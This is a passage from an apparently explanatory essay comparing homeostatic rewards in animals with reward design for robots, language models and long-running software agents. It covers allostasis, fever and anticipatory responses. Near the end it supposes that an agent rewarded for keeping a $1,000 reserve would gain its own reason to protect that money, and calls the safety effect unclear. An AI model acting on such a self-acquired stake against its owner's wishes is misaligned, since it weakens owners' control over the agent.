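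This is the same kind of anticipation as eating before a shortage, so Hull's original theory can't explain it, but homeostatic rewards combined with learning can. Simulated agents with such rewards learned the warming response too. Yoshida and colleagues add the example of fever, which, like the warming response, can be explained without moving the set point. The body stays hotter for a while because this helps it fight an infection and return to normal sooner.

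Allostasis therefore weakens the case for simple drive reduction, but not for homeostatic rewards combined with learning. It also doesn't give homeostatic rewards an advantage over fixed ones. A fixed penalty for being away from the set point has the same optimal policies, as the earlier mathematics showed, so an agent trained with it would learn to prepare in the same way.

An experiment could still distinguish between the theories by testing whether animals can learn a deliberate action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue warns of cold. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can, but read theories of allostasis as allowing only reflexes. The ninth day of the ethanol experiment also shows a risk for artificial agents. An agent that has learned to prepare for a shortage will push itself off balance when the familiar warning comes without a shortage.

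### An agent with nothing to deplete

A deployed language model usually has no internal quantity for a homeostatic reward to regulate. Answering a question uses electricity, but it doesn't deplete any reserve in the model, and the next conversation normally starts from the same weights. A prompt can describe an energy level, as the prompts in *BioBlue* did, but that level exists only in the text, and the model loses nothing if it falls to zero. Rewards also shape a model mainly during training, so by the time people use it, it may no longer receive any reward that could satiate.

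This weakens the comparison considerably for ordinary chatbots. Defenders of homeostatic rewards have mostly had other machines in mind. Yoshida and colleagues discuss simulated bodies and robots, and report that the method has worked on a real robot. A robot's need for energy is much like an animal's, because its battery runs down even when it does nothing useful, and it stops when the battery is flat.

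Software agents that run for weeks are an intermediate case. Such an agent might manage a budget or a backlog of work, both of which persist and run down. A designer could reward it for keeping $1,000 in reserve. But an empty account harms the owner, not the program, so the agent would care about the reserve only as much as training had taught it to. It would also then have a reason to protect the money. It is unclear whether a need of this kind would make the agent safer, because the evidence comes from animals, which die when their regulation fails.

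Capped rewards in language-model training limit the score and don't require the model to have anything like hunger, so they don't depend on this part of the comparison with animals.
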